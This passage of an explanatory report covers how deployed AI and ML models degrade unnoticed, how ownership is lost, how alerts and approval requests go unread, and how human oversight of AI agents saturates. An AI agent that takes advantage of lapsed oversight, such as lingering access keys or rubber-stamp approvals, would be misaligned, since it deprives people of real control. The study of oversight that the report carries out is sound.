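|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened while ranking was still close to its level before launch. In system D, ranking declined early too. The loss of calibration tracked missing inputs and late data much more closely than changes in patient demographics. In A and B, the gaps were largest in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count these gaps the same day, whereas outcomes took between one day and eight weeks to arrive, depending on the system.

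Four systems at one organization are too few to show how common such declines are. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted during the study, so the results apply to models that people leave unchanged.

A much larger study had more mixed results. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days. The researchers recalculated the score for 7.2 million veterans, with outcomes up to 2021. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were later hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The study reported 18,288 more false positives.

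But most of this decline seems to come from a fall in the number of hospitalizations and deaths. In both 2016 and 2020, the top 10% contained about 48% of the veterans who were later hospitalized or died. Between those years, the share of all veterans with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the score captures 48% of them in both years, the expected hit rate in the top 10% falls from about 18% (0.48 × 3.8% / 10%) to about 14% (0.48 × 3.0% / 10%). Staff working through the list would find fewer people who needed help, which is a real drawback, but the score was about as good at identifying those people as before.

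### Where the 91% figure comes from

People often cite Vela, Sharp and colleagues' *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) for the claim that 91% of machine learning models get worse over time. The researchers took 32 datasets: 15 of flight delays at US airports, 11 of share prices, four of waiting times at outpatient facilities and two of weather in Basel. They paired each dataset with four standard types of model and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairings. In each simulation, they trained the model on a year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from a later date and divided the new error by the error at training time. They report degradation in 91% of the pairings.

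None of these was a live system, and nobody retrained or repaired a model between training and testing, so the 91% is the share of pairings that deteriorated when left alone. It's unclear how bad the deterioration was, because the paper sets no minimum increase in error for a pairing to count. The pairings also aren't independent, since storms and market crashes affect many airports or shares at once. Share prices are an especially hard test for some methods. A random forest, one of the four model types, can't predict a value above the highest one in its training data, so it is bound to fail if a share price keeps climbing.

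Vela and colleagues found evidence that models differ greatly in how well they tolerate the same drift. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. They call this deterioration "AI aging" and argue that it is separate from drift, because it occurred even though they chose datasets without abrupt changes. That goes too far, because the expected error of a fixed model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. If the error rises by more than chance would explain, that distribution must have changed, even if a chart of the data looks steady.

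### Three waits before a fix

A silent failure continues until outcomes are known, someone looks at them, and someone acts. The time to detection is the wait for outcomes plus the wait for someone to look at them. Any delay in acting after that adds to the harm.

Suppose a model like Penn's starts to fail on January 1, and a team reviews it on the first day of each quarter using complete 180-day outcomes. Outcomes for patients scored on January 1 are complete on June 30, so at the July 1 review the team has results for only the first two days of the failure, too few to notice the problem. At the October 1 review, it has results for everyone scored through April 4 and finds the problem, 273 days after the failure began. The first 180 days passed before any outcomes were complete, and the other 93 passed before a review had enough of them. If a committee then takes 30 days to approve a fix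 and engineers take another 30 to build and test it, the failure lasts 333 days.

If 20 of the patients a clinic scores each week will die within 180 days, a drop like the one at Penn would make the model miss 3.3 more of them per week, or about 157 over the whole period.

More frequent reviews help only up to a point. With monthly reviews, the team might catch the failure on August 1, 61 days sooner, using a month of complete outcomes. Even with daily reviews, it would still have to wait the 180 days and would need enough cases to tell a failure from bad luck. For example, a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% expects five to default within the year. If eight default, the scorecard may be wrong, but even with a correct scorecard, eight or more would default about one time in eight.

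The team can shorten the wait for outcomes by using partial ones, such as deaths within 60 days, or avoid it by watching signals that don't depend on outcomes. At Penn, the share of appointments flagged and the share of patients without recent laboratory tests were both available every week. A change in either doesn't prove that a model has got worse, but a sudden fall in flags while the patients look much the same is a good reason to investigate. In the Google Play case, the app store could record an install immediately, so nearly all of the six months must have gone by because nobody checked the table's age.

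### Harmless drift and the effects of retraining

Many models keep performing well over time. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in any of their measures between 2016 and 2018. In Vela and colleagues' simulations, some models of patient waiting times and weather kept nearly the same error for several years, even though the data visibly drifted. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* reports that a research model of lung cancer deaths stayed well calibrated on later patients without adjustment, although this was a retrospective test, not live use.

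Drift alarms are also a poor guide to lost performance. The readmission model is wrong more often about older patients. If their share of discharges falls from 50% to 20%, the stability index is 0.42, which counts as a major shift, but the overall error rate improves from 20% to 14%. The reverse change gives the same index and raises the error rate from 14% to 20%. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin. The performance test needs ground truth, so an organization with slow outcomes may have to decide how to respond to an alarm before it knows whether performance has fallen.

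Many organizations retrain on a schedule instead, which can correct drift that nobody has noticed. After the rehabilitation clinic closes, a model refitted to recent patients would reflect the medium band's higher rate of return. But engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed said that schedules are often guesswork. Retraining also requires recent ground truth, and Vela and colleagues note that people in high-risk fields such as healthcare have preferred to avoid automatic retraining because an update can introduce new faults.

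When outcomes take 180 days to observe, retraining can come too late to help with a sudden change. If Penn had retrained its model in September 2020, the newest patients with complete outcomes would have been those scored in March, so nearly all the training data would have predated the pandemic. By the time enough pandemic data had arrived, the scores were already recovering, and a model fitted to that data might have been wrong for later patients.

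Retraining can also hide a fault that needs repair. If a laboratory feed starts dropping a third of its results, a retrained model will rely less on laboratory tests and more on age and diagnosis. Its accuracy may recover enough to bring the chart back within limits, and the hospital then has little reason to look for the missing results.

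## Who is left to look after a system years after launch?

A slow failure may become noticeable only after the person who would have recognized it has left. At the hospital, the data scientist who built the readmission score took another job late in the second year. The hospital kept the code, the model and the training records, so it lost mostly knowledge that nobody had needed to write down while the data scientist was there to answer questions.

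### What leaves with the builder

Suppose the data scientist chose the 20% threshold because it put about 40 names a day on the list, as many as the nurses could call. A successor who finds "0.20" in a settings file can't tell whether it was based on the nurses' capacity or on a clinical judgment about risk. When the hospital hires more nurses, nobody thinks to lower the threshold. If the scores gradually rise, the list gets too long and the nurses start to skip names.

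Knowledge of fragile inputs is harder to replace, because much of it is knowing how to make small repairs. For example, the pharmacy's records might arrive late after every software update, and the data scientist might have learned to rerun the scores the next morning. If nobody reruns them, the model treats every patient on those days as taking no medicines. Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers and found that turnover also undermines the checks meant to catch bad data.

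The data scientist who built the system may also be the only person who knows who uses its output. If the bed-planning office once emailed the data scientist about its forecasts, the data scientist probably warned the office before each refit. The successor has never seen that email, so doesn't warn the office before the next refit.

### Departures and defects in ordinary software

The closest measurements come from ordinary software, where researchers can count both departures and defects. In 2010, Audris Mockus compared staff turnover on a large switching-software project at Avaya, a telecommunications company, with the chance that customers would report a defect. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reports that recent departures were associated with more defects but arrivals were not, and suggests that newcomers may get simple tasks at first. Mockus's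 measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though technical complexity mattered more.

Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied much the same model to Google's Chrome browser and got the opposite result. After controlling for how many people shared each part of the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. The difference may be because Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing and laying people off, whereas Chrome's team was growing quickly. Someone who leaves a growing team probably has colleagues who already know the code, but in a round of layoffs those colleagues may be leaving too.

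Other researchers have studied whether code has fewer faults when one person does most of the work on it. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues found that parts of Windows Vista and Windows 7 tended to have more failures when many people had each changed them a little. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka extended the analysis to individual files in four Microsoft products. Files without a strong owner had, on average, six times as many bugs as files with one.

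Part of that gap may come from how ownership is defined, because a file changed only once always counts as strongly owned and has had little chance to collect bugs. But the number of edits can't explain the whole gap. When Greiler and colleagues used it alone to predict which files had bugs, the predictions were far worse than those based on ownership.

They also interviewed engineers on Microsoft Office, who named handovers between people or teams as one reason a file might lack a strong owner. The engineers worried about files that more people were changing than they had realized, but not about files that a group shared on purpose, with an expert approving the changes.

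The pattern is weaker outside Microsoft. In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc found a significant relation between ownership and software quality in fewer than half of seven open-source projects at best, and module size mattered much more. They partly attributed this to "heroes", people who do a very large share of a project's work. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) found a relation in the open-source programs Eclipse and Firefox as well as in Windows Vista, but its strength varied with how each project worked.

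These findings apply only partly to AI. The studies cover software that people were actively changing, where a departure plausibly does harm because the remaining programmers edit code they don't understand. The hospital's readmission score may go two years without an edit. It becomes less accurate because patients or data feeds change, and after the departure nobody recognizes the decline. The studies also count defects that customers reported or engineers fixed, so they may miss silent failures. Although this has been inferred rather than measured, the loss is probably greater for AI systems, since more of the knowledge is unwritten and there is no complete specification to test against.

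The ownership measures are also little help in judging the risk of a departure. They are based on who changed the code, so if one data scientist wrote 95% of the readmission model, it would count as very strongly owned until the day that person left. Having a single dominant owner may well mean fewer faults while that person stays but a bigger loss when they leave.

### How often owners change

Some of the few published figures on how often software changes owner come from Facebook. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a tool that suggests owners for the company's source files, database tables and other software assets. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, the recorded owner changed about 10,000 times in four months. If each change affected a different pipeline, 10% of the pipelines changed owner in that period. Had changes continued at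 that rate and fallen at random, about 39% of the pipelines would have kept the same owner for three years (0.9<sup>9</sup>).

Ordinary turnover was probably slower than that, because the count includes changes from a deliberate push to assign better owners. But the push would have been pointless if the recorded owners had usually been the right people.

Facebook also had procedures to stop any asset from losing its owner, but Ahlgren and colleagues note that some assets are hard to match with a very suitable owner because the best candidates may have just left the team or the company. The recorded owner might then be someone who inherited the pipeline in a reorganization and has never looked at its code.

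### When the supplier collapses

An organization that buys an AI system may never have employed anyone who knows how it works, so it also depends on the supplier keeping the people who do. In March 2024, the Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed, a chatbot from the Boston company AllHere meant to answer questions from students and parents about grades, attendance and buses. Less than three months later, AllHere laid off what one of its managers called the "vast majority" of its employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* (2024). The district had paid $3 million of a possible $6 million, and its officials said they had no idea what had happened to the company.

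Keierleber (2024) reports in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the contract made the chatbot, Ed, the district's property. But the district could not supply the oversight Ed needed. A spokesperson said it had disabled the chatbot and would restore it only when there was a "human in the loop" again. The web portal that AllHere had built along with Ed was to stay in use whatever happened to the company.

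It isn't clear how quickly the district acted. It said it unplugged Ed on June 14, but in late June a spokesperson was still saying the service would continue. Reporters asked for documents to confirm the date and got no response.

The district had also missed a chance to learn about possible faults. In April, AllHere had laid off Chris Whiteley, its senior director of software engineering, which left one of the people who knew the system best outside both the company and the district. Whiteley told reporters that the chatbot put students' personal information into prompts that didn't need it and sent most requests to servers abroad. Whiteley also said that earlier warnings to the district, its inspector general and state officials got no reply. The inspector general's investigators interviewed Whiteley on July 2, a day after the news site The 74 published the allegations. AllHere denied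 them, according to the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho.

AllHere, the project's supplier, filed for bankruptcy that September. Carvalho, Ed's main champion, resigned during an FBI investigation in June 2026, a little over two years after launch, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). He had denied any wrongdoing and faced no charges at that point.

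Ed was an unusually public case, and it probably affected few students because most schools never had it. Other systems may lose their suppliers with much less publicity. If a hospital runs a purchased model on its own computers, the model can keep producing scores after the supplier closes, but it will get no more updates, and staff will have nobody to call when something looks wrong.

### AI agents without an owner

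Like an orphaned score, an orphaned agent can mislead people, but it can also take actions. An accountant might set up an agent that reads a shared mailbox and pays small invoices, and then leave the company. The agent's access keys keep working until somebody revokes them, and any email to that address can still trigger it. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers an Arrakis report that warns of this combination of lasting access and unsecured triggers.

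It's unclear how many agents lack an owner, and many of the available numbers come from companies that sell protection. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), labeled by VentureBeat as contributor content, draws heavily on Arkose Labs, which sells defenses against bots and online fraud. Arkose surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026, and only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. On average, respondents spent 6% of their security budgets on risks from agents. Arkose benefits if readers find these numbers alarming. The survey figures also don't measure how many agents lack an owner, since a company may know who owns an agent and still have poor records of what it did.

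In Arkose's web traffic figures, 97.7% of visits by AI agents that the company classified as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. If that figure is even roughly right, website operators who see an agent misbehave usually can't tell whom to contact, so outside complaints are less likely to bring an orphaned agent to anyone's attention.

An organization can sometimes work out a system's likely owner from existing records. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (2026) describes an AI system that does this for resources on Amazon's cloud. Code history supported 46% of the owners the researchers verified, and staff directories supported 68%. The method helped most where nobody had recorded the owner. The researchers haven't tested it at a second organization. A likely owner also may not have time to look after the resource.

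### Why upkeep loses out to launches

Even if the builder stays, upkeep competes with other work for their time. Rao and colleagues collected obstacles to monitoring from 87 papers and from three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 attendees. The attendees were not a representative sample, so the workshops can't show how common each obstacle is, but they help explain why an organization might agree that monitoring is important and still not pay for it.

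Competition is one obstacle. Attendees described developers who wanted to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Some pointed out that a supplier has little reason to build monitoring into a product unless customers will pay extra for it.

The expense is greatest when a person has to check the outputs or an agent works on long tasks. Attendees also had trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. An organization without enough experts may measure the wrong things and become overconfident because it doesn't know what it is missing.

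Administrative delays add to this. One attendee described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the rules on research with human subjects, and months more before a new hire could start. A supplier may have replaced the model by then.

Attendees also did not agree on who should monitor deployed systems. They asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who had the power to act on a finding. If a hospital uses a software company's product that runs on a third company's language model, each of the three can reasonably think another is better placed to monitor the product.

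Rewards within organizations also tend to favor new work. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). Ninety-two percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes trouble later in a project. One cause was that building models earned more recognition than looking after data.

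Those interviews were about data work in general, so they support the claim about upkeep only indirectly. But checking feeds, outcomes and drift is largely data work. It may earn even less credit than preparing data for a new model, because successful upkeep often produces no visible change, whereas a launch gives people something to announce.

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 staff hours over eight to ten months. That is about three hours a week, so much of the delay probably came from waiting for people or data. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. He must have had a stricter standard in mind than the one used in the national hospital survey, in which 79% of hospitals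 with predictive models reported some evaluation after launch.

Experts also suggested to KFF Health News that AI systems could monitor other AI systems, with a specialist overseeing both, but they acknowledged that this would cost hospitals even more.

### Eight launches a year and no retirements

The time spent on each model can fall even if total upkeep time does not. Suppose a hospital's AI team has 35 hours a week for upkeep, launches eight models a year and retires none. If it divides the time equally, each model gets 35/(8n) hours a week at the end of year n.

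| Year | Models in use | Hours per model per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.9 |

Nobody decided to cut the time per model by 80%. A manager who checks the budget each year sees the same 35 hours a week, and each launch takes only a little time from any other model. To keep each model at 4.4 hours, the team would need to add 35 hours a week every year, or about one full-time person. Retiring models only partly offsets the decline. If the team retired a quarter of its existing models each year, the total would eventually settle at 32, with 1.1 hours for each.

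An equal split also overstates the time older models get, because new models tend to need more attention and their builders are still around to ask for it. If each new model takes three hours a week in its first year, the eight newest use 24 of the 35 hours. In year two, the remaining 11 hours give the eight older models about 83 minutes each a week. In year five, 32 older models share the same 11 hours and get about 21 minutes each, which may be enough to look at a chart but not to find out why it changed.

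At Stanford's rate of 57.5 hours per model, an annual audit of 40 models would take 2,300 hours. The team has 1,820 hours a year for all its upkeep. A repeat audit would probably go faster than the first, but the team also has to use its 1,820 hours to answer questions, repair data feeds and refit models.

### How organizations drift when nothing goes wrong

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of change in general terms in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both responses tend to move the work closer to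 an accident. People notice costs and workload every day, but they often can't see how close they are to an accident.

Rasmussen argued that backup protections are especially likely to decay under cost pressure. If several defenses guard against the same accident, removing one has no immediate visible effect. Monitoring is this kind of backup. If the readmission model is working, the team can skip a week of checks and notice no difference, except that it gets more of its other work done.

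The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different route in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. After earlier flights, engineers had found O-ring damage that they did not expect from the design. But the shuttles had returned safely, and after analysis the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. They judged later damage against this looser standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

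Rasmussen's account fits the team with 40 models, whose checks become less thorough without any warning, while Vaughan's fits a team that sees warnings and gets used to them. Suppose the hospital approved its score at 85% accuracy and agreed to investigate if accuracy fell below 82%. Accuracy falls to 81%, the investigation finds no harmed patient, and the committee lowers the limit to 80%. A year later, an accuracy of 79% looks like a minor shortfall. The committee had a reason for each decision, but it would probably have rejected a score with 79% accuracy at launch.

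Neither account shows how often such drift ends in harm. Both come from studying accidents, and investigators have little reason to visit an organization that relaxed a check and suffered nothing. The comparison with Challenger is also imperfect, because its engineers could inspect damaged parts after a flight and misjudged what they saw, whereas a team that has stopped collecting outcomes has no such evidence.

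### When less attention makes sense

Some organizations that relaxed a check were probably right to do so. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked whether monitoring should depend on risk, and when an AI feature in a commercial product is too minor to need any. Rao and colleagues also cite Berglund's question of when to stop re-evaluating a model. These were open questions, but there are clear reasons to monitor some systems less. A hospital that spends as much time on a forecast of cafeteria demand as on a sepsis alarm is wasting hours that could protect patients. Some models also stay accurate for years, as the US veterans' risk score did between 2016 and 2018.

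A simple calculation shows how far stability and low stakes justify fewer checks. Suppose a check costs c dollars, a model develops λ faults a year, and each fault costs h dollars for every month it goes unnoticed. If the team checks every T months and always finds a fault that is there, a fault lasts T/2 months on average. The yearly cost of checks and faults together is

12c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

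T = √(24c/(λh))

If a check costs $300, faults occur every two years on average, and a fault costs $3,600 a month, the team should check every two months. A model that develops faults a quarter as often still needs half as many checks, or one every four months. If a fault in that more stable model costs only $400 a month, one check a year is enough. The calculation ignores the delay in getting ground truth, and it treats harm to patients as a sum of money, which a hospital may rightly refuse to do.

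The fault rate is the hardest number to know, because the team learns it by checking. A clean record is also weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. A model with a 22% chance of developing a fault each month would still pass 12 monthly checks in a row about 5% of the time. If the team has stopped checking, it can infer almost nothing about the model's stability from the lack of known faults.

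A model can therefore get the same few minutes of attention a week whether its team cut back sensibly or neglected it. The team with 40 models took none of the steps that make a reduction sensible. In a sensible reduction, somebody with the authority to decide has looked at the model's results and possible harms and has set a date to reconsider. Somebody still reads the signals that take little effort to collect, such as the share of missing inputs. The team has also agreed on what would bring back closer checks, such as a new records system, a new use for the output or the departure of the person who built the model.

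The difference should also show up in how a hospital divides its time across models. A hospital that has cut back sensibly spends more time on the sepsis alarm than on the cafeteria forecast, even if the alarm is ten years old. If attention has simply faded, the time a model gets depends mostly on its age, and an old sepsis alarm gets as little as an old cafeteria forecast.

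## Why do alerts go unread?

The hospital team with 40 models has only a few minutes a week for most of them, so it can't study every chart and relies on alerts to know where to look. Even with carefully set up tests, most alerts will be false, because the team runs many tests and real faults are rare.

### How 2,000 daily tests bury one real fault

Suppose the monitoring software checks 50 inputs for each of the 40 models every day and raises an alert when chance alone would produce a reading that unusual only 1% of the time. That makes 2,000 tests and about 20 false alarms a day. Suppose also that a real fault occurs once every 50 days and the tests catch it 80% of the time. Over 50 days, the team gets an average of about 1,000 false alarms and 0.8 real alerts, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real.

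Sorting the alerts by model doesn't help much. A healthy model with 50 checked inputs has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm each day (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>), so about 16 of the 40 models will seem to need attention every morning.

With a false alarm rate of 0.01% per test, the team would get only 10 false alarms in 50 days, and about one alert in 14 would be real if the tests still caught 80% of faults. But tests with a stricter threshold also miss more faults. The table assumes that normal readings follow a bell curve and that the fault shifts a reading far enough for a test with a 1% false alarm rate to catch it 80% of the time.

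| False alarm rate per test | False alarms in 50 days | Chance of catching the fault | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,251 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 53% | 1 in 189 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29% | 1 in 35 |

The chances in the third column are for a single day. If a fault persists and each day's readings vary independently, the strictest test detects it after 3.4 days on average, compared with 1.25 days for the loosest. The extra delay seems small given 99% fewer false alarms, but the strict test would usually miss a fault that lasts one day, and it does worse on smaller faults. If the 1% test has an even chance of detecting a fault each day, the 0.01% test takes about 12 days on average.

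Real alert streams are probably worse than this, because the calculation includes only chance alarms. Harmless drift sets off more, and one change to a shared data feed can affect dozens of models at once.

The same arithmetic applies to alerts that a model sends to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the rest. But stays without sepsis were about 29 times as common, so clinicians would get about six false alerts for every true one.

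### What on-call engineers do with their alerts

The best account of how people handle such a stream of alerts is *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024). It draws on interviews with 18 engineers, each responsible for a live model, in fields such as banking, advertising and autonomous vehicles. Six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at medium-sized companies and six at companies with 1,000 or more. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and took place during the 2021–2022 academic year. An earlier version, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), describes the method in more detail.

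Six of the 18 described on-call shifts, which typically lasted one or two weeks. The engineer on call was mainly responsible for a model, opened a ticket for each bug or complaint, and wrote up the main problems at the end of the shift. This means every alert has someone assigned to read it, but if six people take turns, each sees the model's alerts only one week in six, which makes it harder to learn what is normal.

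Half of the 18 engineers talked about alerts on individual inputs and predictions. Building these alerts was fairly easy, but choosing the thresholds that trigger them was harder. An engineer at a large cloud computing company said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values". None of the 18 reported that their company had solved this problem.

An engineer who worked on recommendations at another large company said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and guessed that about 90% needed no immediate action. The engineer still acknowledged each one in the company's system, but could recall only one critical alert in years, which had required getting up in the middle of the night. The alerts that could wait weren't necessarily false, but getting so many of them and so few critical ones is likely to produce alert fatigue.

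Other teams silenced alerts, which Shankar and colleagues warn can hide real drops in performance. Experienced engineers preferred to keep the alerts on and filter them by eye, because even a false alarm can be informative to someone who knows a system's usual pattern. New colleagues don't know that pattern, and a manager at a large advertising business said they "freak out" during their first two rotations, so the company has them shadow someone first.

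When an experienced engineer leaves, the team loses this ability to read the alerts. It may also no longer know what the checks mean, a problem five interviewees raised. A successor can find an alert's limit as hard to interpret as the hospital's unexplained 20% threshold. Some teams tried commercial monitoring services instead of writing their own checks, but two engineers complained that the services' statistics were hard to interpret or act on.

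Teams may also keep alerts they don't expect to act on. An engineer at a small finance company told Shankar and colleagues that drift measures probably couldn't prevent a problem, but could help explain one afterwards if somebody asked why performance had dropped. If a team collects measurements mainly to protect itself, it has little reason to read them as they arrive.

Even when someone reads an alert, the team may not fix the problem soon. Ten of the engineers described a shared queue of bugs that was often too long for the team to clear promptly.

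The researchers found participants through their own professional networks and through online groups about running machine learning systems. People in those groups probably take more interest in monitoring than most people who run these systems, so alerts may go unread more often elsewhere. Eighteen interviews can't show how common any of this is.

### Rare events in the laboratory and at work

People can reasonably ignore alerts that have often been false. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true. Extrapolating from 25% to the hospital's 0.08% is uncertain, but the pattern suggests an even lower response rate there.

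People also miss events that they are trying to catch. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this because radar operators were missing signals during long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer that took one small step a second around a blank clock face, and they reported the occasional double step. Each half hour included 12 double steps. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three, so most of the decline in detection came early in the two-hour watch.

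Rarity, as well as tiredness, makes people miss things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

These were laboratory tasks, in which mistakes harmed nobody. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in a working breast cancer clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since they knew the later session was a test.

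Trust in automation can have a similar effect. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system failed. Those whose system had a constant failure rate caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about 80%. When watching the gauges was the only task, both groups did well.

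That experiment probably resembles the hospital more closely than Mackworth's does, though it also took place in a laboratory. The hospital's staff oversee a monitor that usually works while they do other tasks, rather than watching a pointer for two hours as Mackworth's subjects did.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An alert can sit unread in a folder, but an AI agent that asks for permission stops until somebody answers. That person can still approve the request without reading it carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

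Suppose an accounting agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 would do harm, which works out to one every five working days. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request needs 100 minutes a day, while a reviewer who approves each one after three seconds needs 10 minutes. On four days out of five, both get the same results, and a log of approvals looks the same for both.

The requests are also harder to judge than most alerts. A reviewer may have to understand the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the tools it is about to use, and the agent can produce all this faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

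They also argue that oversight gets harder as people lose practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because an operator gets less practice as a machine takes over more of the job, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Careless approvals could also reinforce the behavior a reviewer should have stopped, since developers train many language models on human feedback.

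This position paper draws on other people's work, including self-reports from developers and studies of older kinds of automation. It includes no experiment that follows reviewers over several months, so it can't show how quickly their approvals get worse. Some reviewers may also approve faster because they have learned which requests are harmless, much as experienced on-call engineers learn to skim their alerts. To tell skill from fatigue, an organization would need to know how many harmful requests each reviewer let through.

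The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when agents interact. Ten of the accounting agents would make 2,000 requests a day, which would take almost 17 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

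### Sepsis alerts early in the pandemic

Alert rates can also jump when circumstances change, just as staff have the least time to respond. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, with at most one per patient per day, and compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

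| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

During the pandemic, one model's alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks after that, the model was producing 1,504 alerts a day. The pandemic had the opposite effect on Penn Medicine's mortality model, which flagged fewer patients.

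Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it's unclear how many of the extra alerts were false. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, and many people with COVID-19 were in danger. But hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts mostly for bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert might not have led to the right treatment.

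In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many. The pause would have stopped true alerts as well as false ones. But it was probably better than leaving the alerts on while nurses learned to dismiss them, because the hospital knew it was without this protection and could decide when to restore it.

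### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Warnings can also go unread because nobody was supposed to read them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, described such a case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight Capital was a US brokerage whose automated router sent share orders to stock exchanges. The router followed rules written by programmers and did not use machine learning, but warnings from any deployed system could go unread in the same way.

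In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so certain orders would now activate the old function on the eighth server.

On August 1, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault before trading began, but a reader would still have had to work out why the system was reporting an error about a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

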